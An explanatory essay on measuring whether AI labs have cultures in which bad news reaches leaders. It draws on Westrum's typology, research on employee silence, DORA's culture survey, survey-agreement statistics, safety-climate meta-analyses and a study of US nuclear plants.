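# Measuring whether AI labs have cultures where bad news travels upward

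## What it means for bad news to travel upward

Upward information flow is the movement of warnings and unwelcome findings from the people who notice them to the people with authority to act. Safety researchers study it in aviation, nuclear power and medicine because in many major accidents somebody in the organisation knew of the problem, but the people who could have changed the decision never found out. The same can happen at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A lab's leaders decide whether a new model is safe enough to release largely on the basis of tests that their own staff run and report. How far those decisions deserve trust therefore depends partly on whether staff tell leaders when something is wrong. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so measuring one requires a proxy, which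 is something observable that can stand for it, such as a count of reports or a set of survey answers.

Suppose that nine days before a release, an engineer at an AI lab finds that a colleague misconfigured a safety test. The test was meant to measure how much the model helps with cyberattacks, but a wrong setting cut the model's answers short, so the reassuring score doesn't show what the model can do. The score is already in the draft risk report, which sets out how dangerous the lab judges the model to be. Rerunning the test would take a week. The engineer can tell the team lead, who would then have to tell the executive in charge of the release, who might have to tell the board. Each of them has something to lose by passing the news on, and any of them can understate it. For example, "the score is invalid" can become "one evaluation had a settings issue", which a busy executive may take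 to mean that the problem is already fixed.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the lab releases the model with the bad score, and months later an outsider learns that the lab relied on a faulty test. The outsider can't tell from this whether nobody noticed the wrong setting, the engineer noticed and kept quiet, or the executive heard about it and released the model anyway.

*Getting information flow*, a talk by the sociologist Ron Westrum (2016) to a Canadian summit on transport safety, gives real examples of each. Two come from the discovery of the ozone hole. British scientists in Antarctica measured the ozone layer getting thinner, while an American satellite with an instrument built to measure ozone seemed to show no thinning. The satellite was working, but a computer on the ground was discarding the abnormal readings, so the Americans did not notice. The British did notice,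 but they held back their data for three years because they did not want to look stupid.

Westrum gives an example of a warning that people heard but did not act on. Before the Fukushima disaster, an expert named Kunihiko Shimazaki warned that a tsunami might reach 50 feet. The seawall was 17 feet high. Committees edited his opinion out of their reports, so anyone who read only the finished reports would have concluded that nobody had raised the matter. The wave that came was 40 feet high. Sometimes superiors act on a warning only when the sender makes inaction risky for them. Jack Broughton commanded a US squadron of F-106 fighters, whose ejection seat had killed 13 pilots. He refused to fly the planes unless a three-star general took personal responsibility for the next death, and the general gave in.

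These failures leave different traces, which matters for measurement. The log of internal concerns will be empty both at a lab where nobody spots problems and at one where everybody hides them, but it may be full at a lab whose leaders ignore warnings. The remedies also differ, because better protection for people who speak up doesn't help when nobody has noticed the problem.

In a mixed case, a report does go up but is false. Westrum cites a field study by professors at the Army War College, who found that US Army units had more training requirements than hours to meet them. Commanders could not change the requirements, so they chose which to fulfil and lied about the rest, and the Army's top leaders did not know. A lab with a long list of compulsory tests and a short window before release would put its staff in a similar position.

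### Westrum's typology

In 1988, Westrum began sorting organisations by how they handle information. His typology is based on the idea that leaders show their staff what matters to them through what they reward, punish and pay attention to. Staff who share the leaders' preoccupations do well, and the rest learn to adjust, sometimes after suffering for it. Westrum distinguishes three such preoccupations, each of which produces a different type of organisation.

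An organisation becomes pathological when its leaders care most about their own power and glory. People then withhold information, dole it out or use it against rivals. An organisation becomes bureaucratic when its leaders care most about rules, positions and departmental turf. Information then goes through the standard channels at their usual speed, even in a crisis. In a generative organisation, leaders care most about the mission, and people ask who needs the information now and will cross departmental lines to deliver it.

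DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has built a short questionnaire on Westrum's typology. Its guide *Generative organizational culture* reproduces Westrum's comparison of the three types, which is given below in slightly different words.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
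| Bearers of bad news | Leaders punish them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | People define it narrowly | People share the risks |
| Links between departments | Leaders discourage them | Leaders tolerate them | Leaders encourage them |
| Failure | Leads to a scapegoat | Leads to justice | Leads to inquiry |
| New ideas | Leaders crush them | They cause problems | People put them into practice |

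In a pathological lab, people use the engineer's discovery against the colleague who set up the test, or against that colleague's boss. In a generative lab, the engineer writes to the release executive the same afternoon and nobody minds. In a bureaucratic lab, the engineer files a ticket with the evaluations team, and it waits for the monthly review, which takes place two days after the release. Nobody has hidden anything or broken a rule. Westrum regards bureaucracy as a kind of default, in the middle of the distribution, and sees the influence of leaders most clearly at the two extremes.

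Westrum concedes that the typology has limits. It covers only part of an organisation's culture, and the link between type and performance is a statistical tendency with many exceptions. A single department can be generative inside a company that is not. A greater problem for safety is that good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are. A lab whose leaders saw their mission as shipping before a competitor could do well on every row of the table and still pass on safety findings slowly, because staff would send news first to whoever needed it for the launch. Whether the better types have fewer accidents is a separate and harder question.

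Westrum also distinguishes six responses to a sign of trouble. They are easier to apply than the three types because a response is a dated event that someone can look up.

| Response | What people do | Invented example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Silence or punish the person who raised it | A manager takes the engineer off the evaluations team and tells the others to drop the subject |
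| Encapsulation | Isolate the message so that it goes no further | The manager thanks the engineer and files the finding in a folder that the release team cannot open |
| Public relations | Play down the significance | The lab adds a sentence to its risk report saying that all evaluations have limitations |
| Local fix | Repair the one case | The engineer reruns the one test with the right setting |
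| Global fix | Repair the problem wherever it occurs | The team checks every test that shares the setting, including tests of models already on sale |
| Inquiry | Look for the underlying cause | The lab investigates how the wrong setting got through review, and whether the deadline played a part |

Westrum associates suppression with pathological organisations, global fixes and inquiry with generative ones, and the three responses in between with bureaucracies. In the same 2016 talk, he describes an ATR-72 airliner that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 because of an instability that had already caused a sister aircraft to crash. The manufacturer had known of the instability and kept it out of the earlier accident report, a nearly pure case of encapsulation.

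Westrum's model of inquiry is a Massachusetts hospital that audited 279 prostate biopsies after a urologist became suspicious, and found 20 wrong diagnoses. The hospital then announced an outside audit of some 6,000 more, reported itself to the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. By its own account, it lost no business. Few organisations go that far. A single response is weak evidence of an organisation's type, because some faults are local and need only a local fix. Repeated local fixes to the same fault would be stronger evidence.

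### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Some of the reluctance to pass on bad news has nothing to do with organisations. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named it the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's experiment. While each participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some news, which was either good or bad. The experimenters left, and shortly afterwards the absent person, who was an actor, walked in. Thirty-five of the 36 participants mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also said so, but when it was bad only 26 percent did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

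A follow-up two years later is perhaps more relevant to workplaces. Participants again learned of good or bad news for someone, and then met either that person or a neutral third party. Of those who met the third party, 85 percent passed on the message and said whether it was good or bad. Of those who met the person concerned, everyone with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. If the same holds in a company, a problem can be widely known among employees without the person it concerns hearing of it.

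People who deliver bad news have some reason to be wary. In one experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether each participant won an extra two dollars, and a colleague read the number out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, even though the colleague had only read out the number.

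Fear of what the recipient will think may not be the main reason people withhold bad news, however. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined knowing a close friend's exam result and rated how reluctant they would be to share it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of taking the blame, and fear of making a bad impression did not predict it. But the students only imagined the situation, and a friend, unlike a manager, has no power over their pay.

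Interviews with employees give a more self-protective picture. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, spoke to 40 people with full-time jobs in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them had, at least once, felt unable to raise a concern with a boss although they thought it important. Among the reasons they gave:

- 30 percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer"
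- 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship they relied on
- 25 percent thought speaking up would make no difference
- 22.5 percent feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion
- 20 percent did not want to harm or embarrass someone else

Nearly a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. The volunteers came from part-time MBA classes at one university and knew the study was about speaking to superiors, so the 85 percent figure can't be generalized to other workplaces. The reasons they gave are more useful than the rate. Outright retaliation ranks below subtler social consequences, so a company that forbids retaliation has addressed only one of these reasons.

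People most often kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35 percent). Several interviewees said they could discuss a particular task but not a wider organisational issue. By that pattern, the engineer might well report that a setting was wrong, but would find it harder to tell an executive "We test in too much of a hurry to catch this kind of thing", which is probably more useful to know.

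Milliken and colleagues also found the corridor effect outside the laboratory. Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 believed that co-workers knew of the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Many had learned not to speak up by watching what happened to others. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) had set out to explain this widespread withholding of information about potential problems, treating it as a property of the organisation and not just the combined effect of individual employees' nervousness.

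*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account by Morrison and Milliken, traces employees' silence to top management. Managers dislike negative feedback, and find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Such managers seldom ask for employees' views and respond with irritation to those they get. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless. This conclusion may be exaggerated, because if someone dissents and later misses a promotion for unrelated reasons, colleagues will connect the two. Management may then mistake the silence for consensus. This cycle is difficult to break or measure, partly because the people in it cannot easily see or discuss it.

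Head and colleagues' own experiment points to a possible remedy. Students played middle managers who were instructed to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The researchers expected them to use memos for bad news, but the students chose to deliver it in person more often than by memo or telephone. The researchers suggest that the managerial role and the explicit instruction led them to do so. The study was small, and the news travelled down the hierarchy, which is the easier direction. Still, a lab can make reporting a faulty test part of someone's job, and that may work better than urging everyone to speak up.

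### Culture, climate and psychological safety

Writers in this field often use four recurring terms loosely, including safety culture and safety climate. Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that govern how an organisation treats danger. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) use Guldenmund's definition, which is the parts of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to risk. They adopt Zohar's definition of safety climate as employees' shared perceptions of workplace safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers study culture through observation and interviews, and climate with questionnaires, so climate is cheaper to measure. It also changes faster. If a respected head of safety resigned from a lab, climate scores might drop within a week, while the staff's assumptions about who may delay a release stayed the same.

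Psychological safety is a narrower concept. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a shared belief among team members that they can safely take interpersonal risks within the team, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. It need not involve physical danger or dangerous technology, and it doesn't mean that everyone gets along. Psych Safety's summary of the paper distinguishes it from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement.

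A speak-up culture is a workplace where people raise concerns without expecting to suffer for it. The term covers the whole organisation, including its internal reporting channels, which are formal and often anonymous routes for staff to raise concerns. Its opposite is what Morrison and Milliken call a climate of silence, in which people share the view that speaking up is dangerous or futile.

A lab can have some of these properties without the others. The engineer's team may be psychologically safe, so that the team lead hears about the wrong setting within the hour, but the team lead may report to an executive who shuts out anyone with a reason for delay. A survey of the team would miss this problem. A lab can also have a speak-up culture of a sort, in which leaders welcome every concern and thank the sender but do nothing. Neither psychological safety nor a speak-up culture guarantees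 that anyone will notice a fault, which takes expertise and time to look.

### Why AI labs are an unusual object

Most of the research on these subjects comes from workplaces that differ from AI labs in ways that affect measurement. Airlines, refineries and hospitals have long accident records that researchers can use to check survey results. AI labs have few such records, and the harms that worry their staff most are rare or still to come, and would fall largely on people outside the company. Lab staff also disagree about what the dangers are, whereas everyone at a refinery agrees that a fire is bad news. Two competent AI researchers can look at the same test result and disagree about whether it counts as bad news.

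Labs are secretive, for commercial and security reasons, so outsiders see little of what staff report to their managers. Many employees hold equity, so a warning that delays a release may cost both the person who gives it and their colleagues money. This strengthens the fear of harming others that came up in the interviews on silence. Releases also follow one another quickly, so a finding that takes three weeks to reach senior managers can arrive after the decision it concerned, even if nobody meant to hold it back.

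Employees of AI labs publicly argue about the risks of their own products in essays, interviews and open letters, to a degree that would be strange at an oil company. This gives researchers material they rarely have elsewhere, but the material is ambiguous. An employee may publish a criticism because the lab tolerates dissent, or because nobody inside would listen.

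## A seven-question survey of software companies

The people who answer DORA's questionnaire on Westrum's typology write software, release it often and find faults in it under deadline, which is close to the work of an AI lab. DORA, originally DevOps Research and Assessment, is now part of Google Cloud and studies how companies get a change from a programmer's machine to their users. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. According to IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021), which the publisher adapted from a book by DORA's founders, the founders chose Westrum's model because they wanted a model of culture that was well defined, that they could measure, and that might predict performance.

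### Six statements and an average

The current questionnaire has six statements. An earlier version had a seventh, that failure leads to inquiry. Respondents rate how far they agree that:

- people actively look for information
- nobody punishes those who bring news of failures or other bad news
- people share responsibilities
- the organisation encourages and rewards work across departments
- people treat failures mainly as chances to improve the system
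- people welcome new ideas

Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neither agree nor disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). DORA advises presenting the statements together, without a title or labels, and averaging the answers into a single score.

Only one of the six statements is directly about people who bring bad news, so the average can hide the answer that matters most here. Someone who strongly agrees with the other five statements, but strongly disagrees that messengers go unpunished, scores (5 × 7 + 1) / 6 = 6, which looks like an excellent culture. A lab that used the questionnaire would need to look at answers to the messenger statement separately.

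A lab that neglects messengers, as Westrum's bureaucracies do, can also score well on that statement, because it covers only punishment. The engineer whose ticket about the faulty safety test sits unread until after the release hasn't been punished, and could honestly answer 7. To tell neglect from a good response, the lab would have to ask what happened the last time someone raised a problem.

Most of the statements in DORA's guide begin "On my team", but all six in DORA's *Survey Questions* for its core model are about "my organization". An engineer with a sympathetic team lead and a hostile release executive might answer the two versions very differently. DORA permits minor rewording, and lists looking only at local team culture as a common mistake. A lab could ask both versions, and a large gap between the answers would suggest that news travels freely within teams but stops somewhere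 above them.

### What the researchers found

In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report on four years of research that began in late 2013. They collected more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations, which ranged from startups with fewer than five employees to companies with more than 10,000, and included banks, hospitals and government bodies. Higher culture scores were statistically associated with better software delivery, better organisational performance and greater job satisfaction. The studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured culture and performance at the same time and did not follow organisations to see which changed first.

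DORA has refined its measures of software delivery since then. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) sets out the current ones in two groups. Throughput covers how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of changes that fail and the share of releases that are unplanned repairs after an incident. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software, notes in his foreword to the book that effective organisations get finished code running in about an hour, while others take months.

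Forsgren and colleagues also concluded that working practices affect culture. Two sets of practices were associated with better scores: lean management, and continuous delivery, in which a team keeps its software ready for release at any time. If that is right, a lab could improve its culture by changing how its staff work. For example, it could follow every invalid test with a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the causes of a failure without looking for a culprit. DORA recommends these reviews because they remove a reason to hide problems.

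### Whether DORA still uses the statements

DORA still publishes and recommends the statements, but has largely dropped them from its main reports. It lists the questions behind each report, and the *Survey Questions* for the 2024 annual report include none of the six statements. They reappear in the *Survey Questions* for DORA's March 2025 report on generative AI. That report built on the 2024 findings, so DORA may well have asked about culture in 2024 and left the answers out of the annual report.

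The *Survey Questions* for the September 2025 annual report instead have a block called "Learning culture". It covers whether the team's goals are clear, how often it analyses its performance, whether a poor result changes its plans, whether its measurements reflect reality, and whether colleagues encourage curiosity and questions. The question about poor results is relevant to a lab because it concerns what people do with bad news once they have it, but the block doesn't cover what happens to the person who brings it. The December 2025 report on AI capabilities also lists no Westrum statements.

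The newer reports therefore give little evidence on whether Westrum's culture still predicts performance now that programmers work with AI. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) repeats the general claim that certain technical and cultural practices predict software delivery performance. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses to the 2025 survey and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, and they describe AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and dysfunctions. This description fits the older findings about culture but does not test them.

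### From individual answers to a group's climate

A safety climate is something a group shares, so measuring it with a survey of individuals' opinions takes two checks, which people often confuse. One concerns the survey's statements and the other concerns the respondents.

Cronbach's alpha is a check on the statements. It measures how closely people's answers to them rise and fall together. For statements whose answers vary by similar amounts, it is

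α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where k is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. With six statements and an average correlation of 0.4, alpha is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) gives the same figure, 0.80, for a comparable scale of psychological safety, and calls it good. DORA's guide describes its own statements as "highly valid and reliable" without giving an alpha.

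A high alpha is the justification for averaging the answers. It implies that few people answer 7 to five statements and 1 to the sixth, but those few may be the people a lab needs to hear from. Alpha also rises with the number of statements, so twelve statements with an average correlation of only 0.25 would reach 0.80 as well. A high alpha doesn't show what the statements have in common. If contented employees agree with every pleasant statement about their employer, alpha will be high even though the survey is measuring contentment.

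Nor does alpha show whether colleagues agree with each other. For that, researchers use an agreement index, r_wg, which compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread they would expect if everyone answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers and σ² is the variance of random answers. If there are A answer options and each is equally likely, σ² = (A² − 1)/12. For a seven-point scale that is 48/12 = 4. An r_wg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the team's answers varied as much as random answers would.

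Suppose that two teams of five at an AI lab rate the statement that nobody punishes the bearers of bad news.

| | Answers | Mean | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Team B | 7, 7, 2, 2, 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

For team A, r_wg is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. Its members largely agree, so the mean of 6 is a fair description of the team. For team B, r_wg is 1 − 7.5/4 = −0.875. Researchers set negative values to zero because agreement worse than random has no useful meaning on this scale. Team B has no shared climate, and none of its members gave the mean answer of 5.

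The average across both teams is 5.5, which an executive could find reassuring even though two people believe that the lab punishes those who report bad news. These two may have misjudged their colleagues, or they may be the ones who run the safety tests and have seen what happens when a result threatens a release date. The lab can't determine which from the survey, but it can use the low agreement to decide where to investigate. A lab that publishes only a company-wide average leaves this information out.

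High agreement can also be misleading, because the formula assumes that people with no shared view would use all seven options equally. Employees may avoid the bottom of the scale whatever they think. If people throughout a lab answered 5, 6 or 7 equally often, regardless of their team, the variance would be about 0.67 and r_wg about 0.83. Every team would then appear to have a shared climate, even though its members shared only a habit of answering politely.

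DORA's data are poorly suited to this check. Its 23,000 responses, collected over four years from 2,000 organisations, average about a dozen per organisation, and a company with 10,000 employees may have hundreds of teams. The results are good evidence about how individuals' views of their workplace relate to the performance they report, but weaker evidence about the culture of whole teams or companies. An AI lab could do better by inviting every member of every team to respond. Duke Health publishes benchmarks for individual work settings as well as whole facilities, and a lab would also need results at that finer level. In a team of five, however, it is hard to report results without exposing who said what.

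### What the link with performance is worth

The outcome in DORA's research is software delivery, not safety. If the engineer's lab releases its model on schedule with the invalid cyberattack score, and the software runs smoothly, the release counts as a success on all five of DORA's measures, even though the model may be dangerous. The measure of recovery time also leaves out outages unrelated to a change to the software.

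DORA's defenders argue that fast teams need not be careless. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) credits DORA with showing that the best performers do well on both speed and stability, so a company need not choose between them. IT Revolution adds that Westrum developed the typology to predict safety outcomes, and that in a hospital safety outcomes are performance outcomes. Both points have some merit. But the share of changes that failed did not fit statistically with the book's other three delivery measures, so the combined score that culture predicted reflects only speed and recovery. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, a review of the year by the programme's lead, also writes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability in organisations whose foundations are weak. The hospital comparison works less well for AI labs, because a lab can perform very well for its customers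 while creating risks for everyone else.

Another difficulty is that the respondents choose themselves. DORA recruits at least partly through open invitations, such as the one that Harvey and Park (2025) posted on Google Cloud's blog, *Get better at getting better*. People who answer are probably more interested in good software practice than most programmers are, and may work at companies that share that interest. In *My Foreword to Accelerate*, Fowler recommends the book but wonders how well its sample represents the industry. A lab surveying its own staff would know whom it had invited, but the staff most afraid to speak up might also be the least likely to respond. The lab should therefore publish response rates for each team and treat a low rate as a possible warning sign.

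A more serious weakness is that the same people report both the culture and the performance. In the core model's questionnaire, each respondent rates whether messengers go unpunished and whether the organisation is profitable, efficient and achieving its goals. A respondent's mood, after a promotion or a lost argument with a manager for example, may push all of these ratings up or down together. The two sets of answers will then correlate even if culture has no effect on performance, a problem researchers call common-method bias. It probably distorts the results for organisational performance more than those for delivery, because mood is less likely to affect an answer like "less than one day" than a rating of "My organization operates efficiently". Even so, few people know their company's failure rate precisely, and those who don't may guess from their general impression.

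Performance could also affect culture. Managers find it easy to be gracious about failures when there are few. A team whose releases keep breaking has more bad news to deliver, and delivers it to people who are already tired and under pressure. The paper's finding that working practices influence culture makes it harder to tell which causes which, since good practices could improve both the culture score and the delivery figures without either affecting the other.

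*A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) reports that Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, and Kersten recommend that companies use both surveys and data from their own systems. Automatic records can't capture culture, job satisfaction or burnout, and survey answers can expose faults in how a company collects its records. Fowler also wants other teams to confirm DORA's findings by other methods, and he sees Google's study of its own teams as a start. Over two years, Google's researchers conducted more than 200 interviews and examined over 250 attributes of more than 180 teams. They concluded that how members work together matters more than who they are. This supports the general idea that team culture affects performance, though effectiveness at Google is again not the same as safety.

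An AI lab could test its culture survey by comparing teams' scores with an outcome from a separate source, the lab's own records. One such outcome is the number of days between a tester logging an invalid result and the release executive learning of it. If teams with high scores passed on these findings no faster than teams with low scores, the lab would have good reason to distrust its survey.

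## Do safety questionnaires predict accidents?

For decades, safety researchers have compared employees' questionnaire answers with separate records, mostly of accidents. A lab could run the same kind of test on its own culture survey. The researchers' questionnaires measure safety climate, which covers training, procedures and managers' commitment to safety as well as the reporting of problems, so they are only partly about upward information flow.

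Dov Zohar's 1980 factory study, which began this line of work, found that workers' answers were related to safety audit scores. But an audit score is an expert's opinion, and a factory can score well and still have accidents. In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show an actual link between safety climate and safety performance.

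### What the pooled studies found

Since then, several teams have pooled the existing studies in meta-analyses, which average the studies' results and give more weight to larger studies. The results are correlations between climate scores and accidents, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of −1 would mean that accidents fell by a fixed amount for each point that climate scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

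In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) built on meta-analyses by Clarke (2006) and Christian and colleagues (2009), paying particular attention to whether the accidents happened before or after employees filled in the questionnaire.

| Meta-analysis | Whose climate score | When the accidents happened | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups mixed | Before the survey | −0.22 |
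| Clarke | Individuals and groups mixed | After the survey | −0.33 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Before or after | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Before or after | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Before the survey | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before the survey | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After the survey | −0.24 |

All seven figures are negative, so better climates go with fewer accidents. The link is stronger for groups than for individuals. Whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, and one person's answers partly reflect temperament, but averaging over a whole site reduces both kinds of noise. An AI lab should therefore expect team or company scores to be more predictive than any one person's answers.

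These figures slightly overstate how well a real questionnaire predicts accidents, because researchers adjust the raw correlation to estimate what it would be if the questionnaire had no random error. For later injuries, Beus and colleagues' adjustment strengthens the correlation only from −0.22 to −0.24.

Christian and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that the link between questionnaire scores and accidents comes from respondents' mood affecting both sets of answers. If it did, the link should be strongest where employees report their own accidents. For groups, it was stronger with medical and official records (−0.42) than with self-reports (−0.21), although only two studies of groups used self-reports.

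*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), another large meta-analysis, covered 203 samples with more than 186,000 people. In every industry examined, a supportive environment explained more of the variation in safety outcomes than any other factor. The meta-analysis treated safety climate as one part of that environment, so the result is less direct evidence about climate.

Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace, so climate may be a strong predictor in some places and useless in others. The only aspect of climate that consistently predicted later injuries was employees' perception of management's commitment to safety, with a correlation of −0.30.

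Questions about safety reporting, the aspect closest to upward information flow, were equally predictive, with a correlation of −0.30, but that figure comes from only three results. Questions about safety communication had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that workplaces with better communication had slightly more injuries afterwards, though with four results that could easily be chance. Still, a lab shouldn't assume that every question about information predicts accidents.

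Accident records also depend on people passing on bad news. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. If people hide injuries most where the safety climate is worst, those workplaces will look safer than they are, and the measured link between climate and accidents will be weaker than the real one.

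A badly designed questionnaire can make the link between its scores and accidents look stronger than it is. Many climate surveys ask how dangerous the job is. Roofers can truthfully say theirs is very dangerous even if their employer takes every precaution, and they will also have more accidents than clerks. Beus et al. (2019) warn that such questions bias the results. An AI lab would make the same mistake by asking staff whether its models could cause a catastrophe, because their answers would measure their beliefs about AI rather than how the lab treats warnings.

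### Accidents also change the answers

Suppose the engineer's lab releases its model with the invalid cyberattack score, criminals use the model in an attack, and the lab surveys its staff a month later. The survey scores fall because staff have just learned how the lab treats safety. An analyst who compared that survey with the past year's incidents would find a link between a poor safety climate and an incident, but the survey scores fell after the incident.

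Earlier researchers often used past accidents as a convenient test of whether climate affects accidents. Beus and colleagues argue that these studies test the reverse, whether accidents affect climate. In their results, past injuries predicted group climate slightly better (−0.29) than group climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). They call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. Clarke's figures show the opposite pattern. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, but there is good reason to discount any study that counts a link with past accidents as a success for the questionnaire.

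Studies of later accidents don't settle the matter either. A site with old machinery may have accidents and poor survey scores every year, so that each survey appears to predict the next accident. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), a newer meta-analysis, also includes employees' personality traits among the possible influences on climate. A lab could raise its score by hiring more trusting people, with no effect on its models. A stricter test would be whether climate predicts accidents better than the site's previous accident record does.

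Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, examined how the link between survey responses and incidents depends on timing. They surveyed a multinational chemical manufacturer and matched 7,467 responses from 42 sites in 12 countries with more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and the two years after the survey. The company sorted incidents by severity, from events that staff reported as learning opportunities, through near misses, to incidents that caused more serious damage. For each level, the researchers calculated incident rates over one month, then two months, and so on.

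Safety climate and incidents each predicted the other, but the survey predicted the more severe incidents only up to three months ahead. If incidents had been counted by the year, as in most studies, climate would have seemed not to predict severe incidents at all. Beus and colleagues had already found that the link between climate and later injuries weakened over longer periods.

The three-month figure comes from one company, and the researchers tried many periods, so it may not hold elsewhere. Bergman and colleagues also describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which work groups' safety climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth year but not the third or fourth. Still, a lab that surveys its staff once a year and releases models every few months may be relying on outdated answers.

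### What a correlation of 0.24 is worth

If climate and accident records both follow bell curves and are linearly related (statisticians call this a bivariate normal model), a correlation can be turned into a probability. Let r be the size of the correlation, ignoring the minus sign. The chance that a site is in the better half for both climate and accidents is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all sites are in the better half for climate, so the chance that one of those is also in the better half for accidents is twice as large:

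P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

P is 50 percent when there is no correlation, about 56 percent when r is 0.2, 58 percent when r is 0.24 and 63 percent when r is 0.39. These figures are approximate because real accident counts include many zeros and don't follow a bell curve.

Suppose a regulator can inspect only 50 of its 100 sites. If the correlation between climate scores and accident records is 0.24 and the regulator picks the 50 sites with the worst climate scores, about 29 of them will be in the worse half for accidents, compared with 25 if it picked at random. Finding four more of these sites may well justify the price of a questionnaire. But someone who used climate scores to judge which of two AI labs had the better accident record would be right only about 58 percent of the time, assuming the correlation was as strong in AI labs as in industry.

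### The US nuclear plants

The study closest to what an AI regulator would want covers almost every nuclear power plant in the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), who worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, describe it in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take an online survey. About half responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the 65 sites. One of the two missing sites opted out because it was preparing for another review.

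The researchers began with 110 statements and cut them to 60, which fell into nine groups:

- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- priority of safety over other goals
- quality of training

They called the result a measure of safety culture, although it is closer to what other researchers call climate. The average answer was 5.61 on a seven-point scale. They then compared each site's average with 11 indicators for 2010 and for 2011. The NRC supplied the first seven indicators in the table below and INPO the other four, so the respondents did not rate their own plant's performance. An asterisk marks correlations statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a correlation at least that large would arise less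 than 5 percent of the time if there were no real relationship.

| Indicator | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concern human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concern identifying and resolving problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
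| Recurring weaknesses that the plant was not dealing with well enough | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The indicators overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that count suggests, but it is still hard to dismiss. Plants with better scores had fewer unplanned shutdowns in both years. They also had fewer findings about identifying and resolving problems, which is the indicator closest to what an AI lab would want to know.

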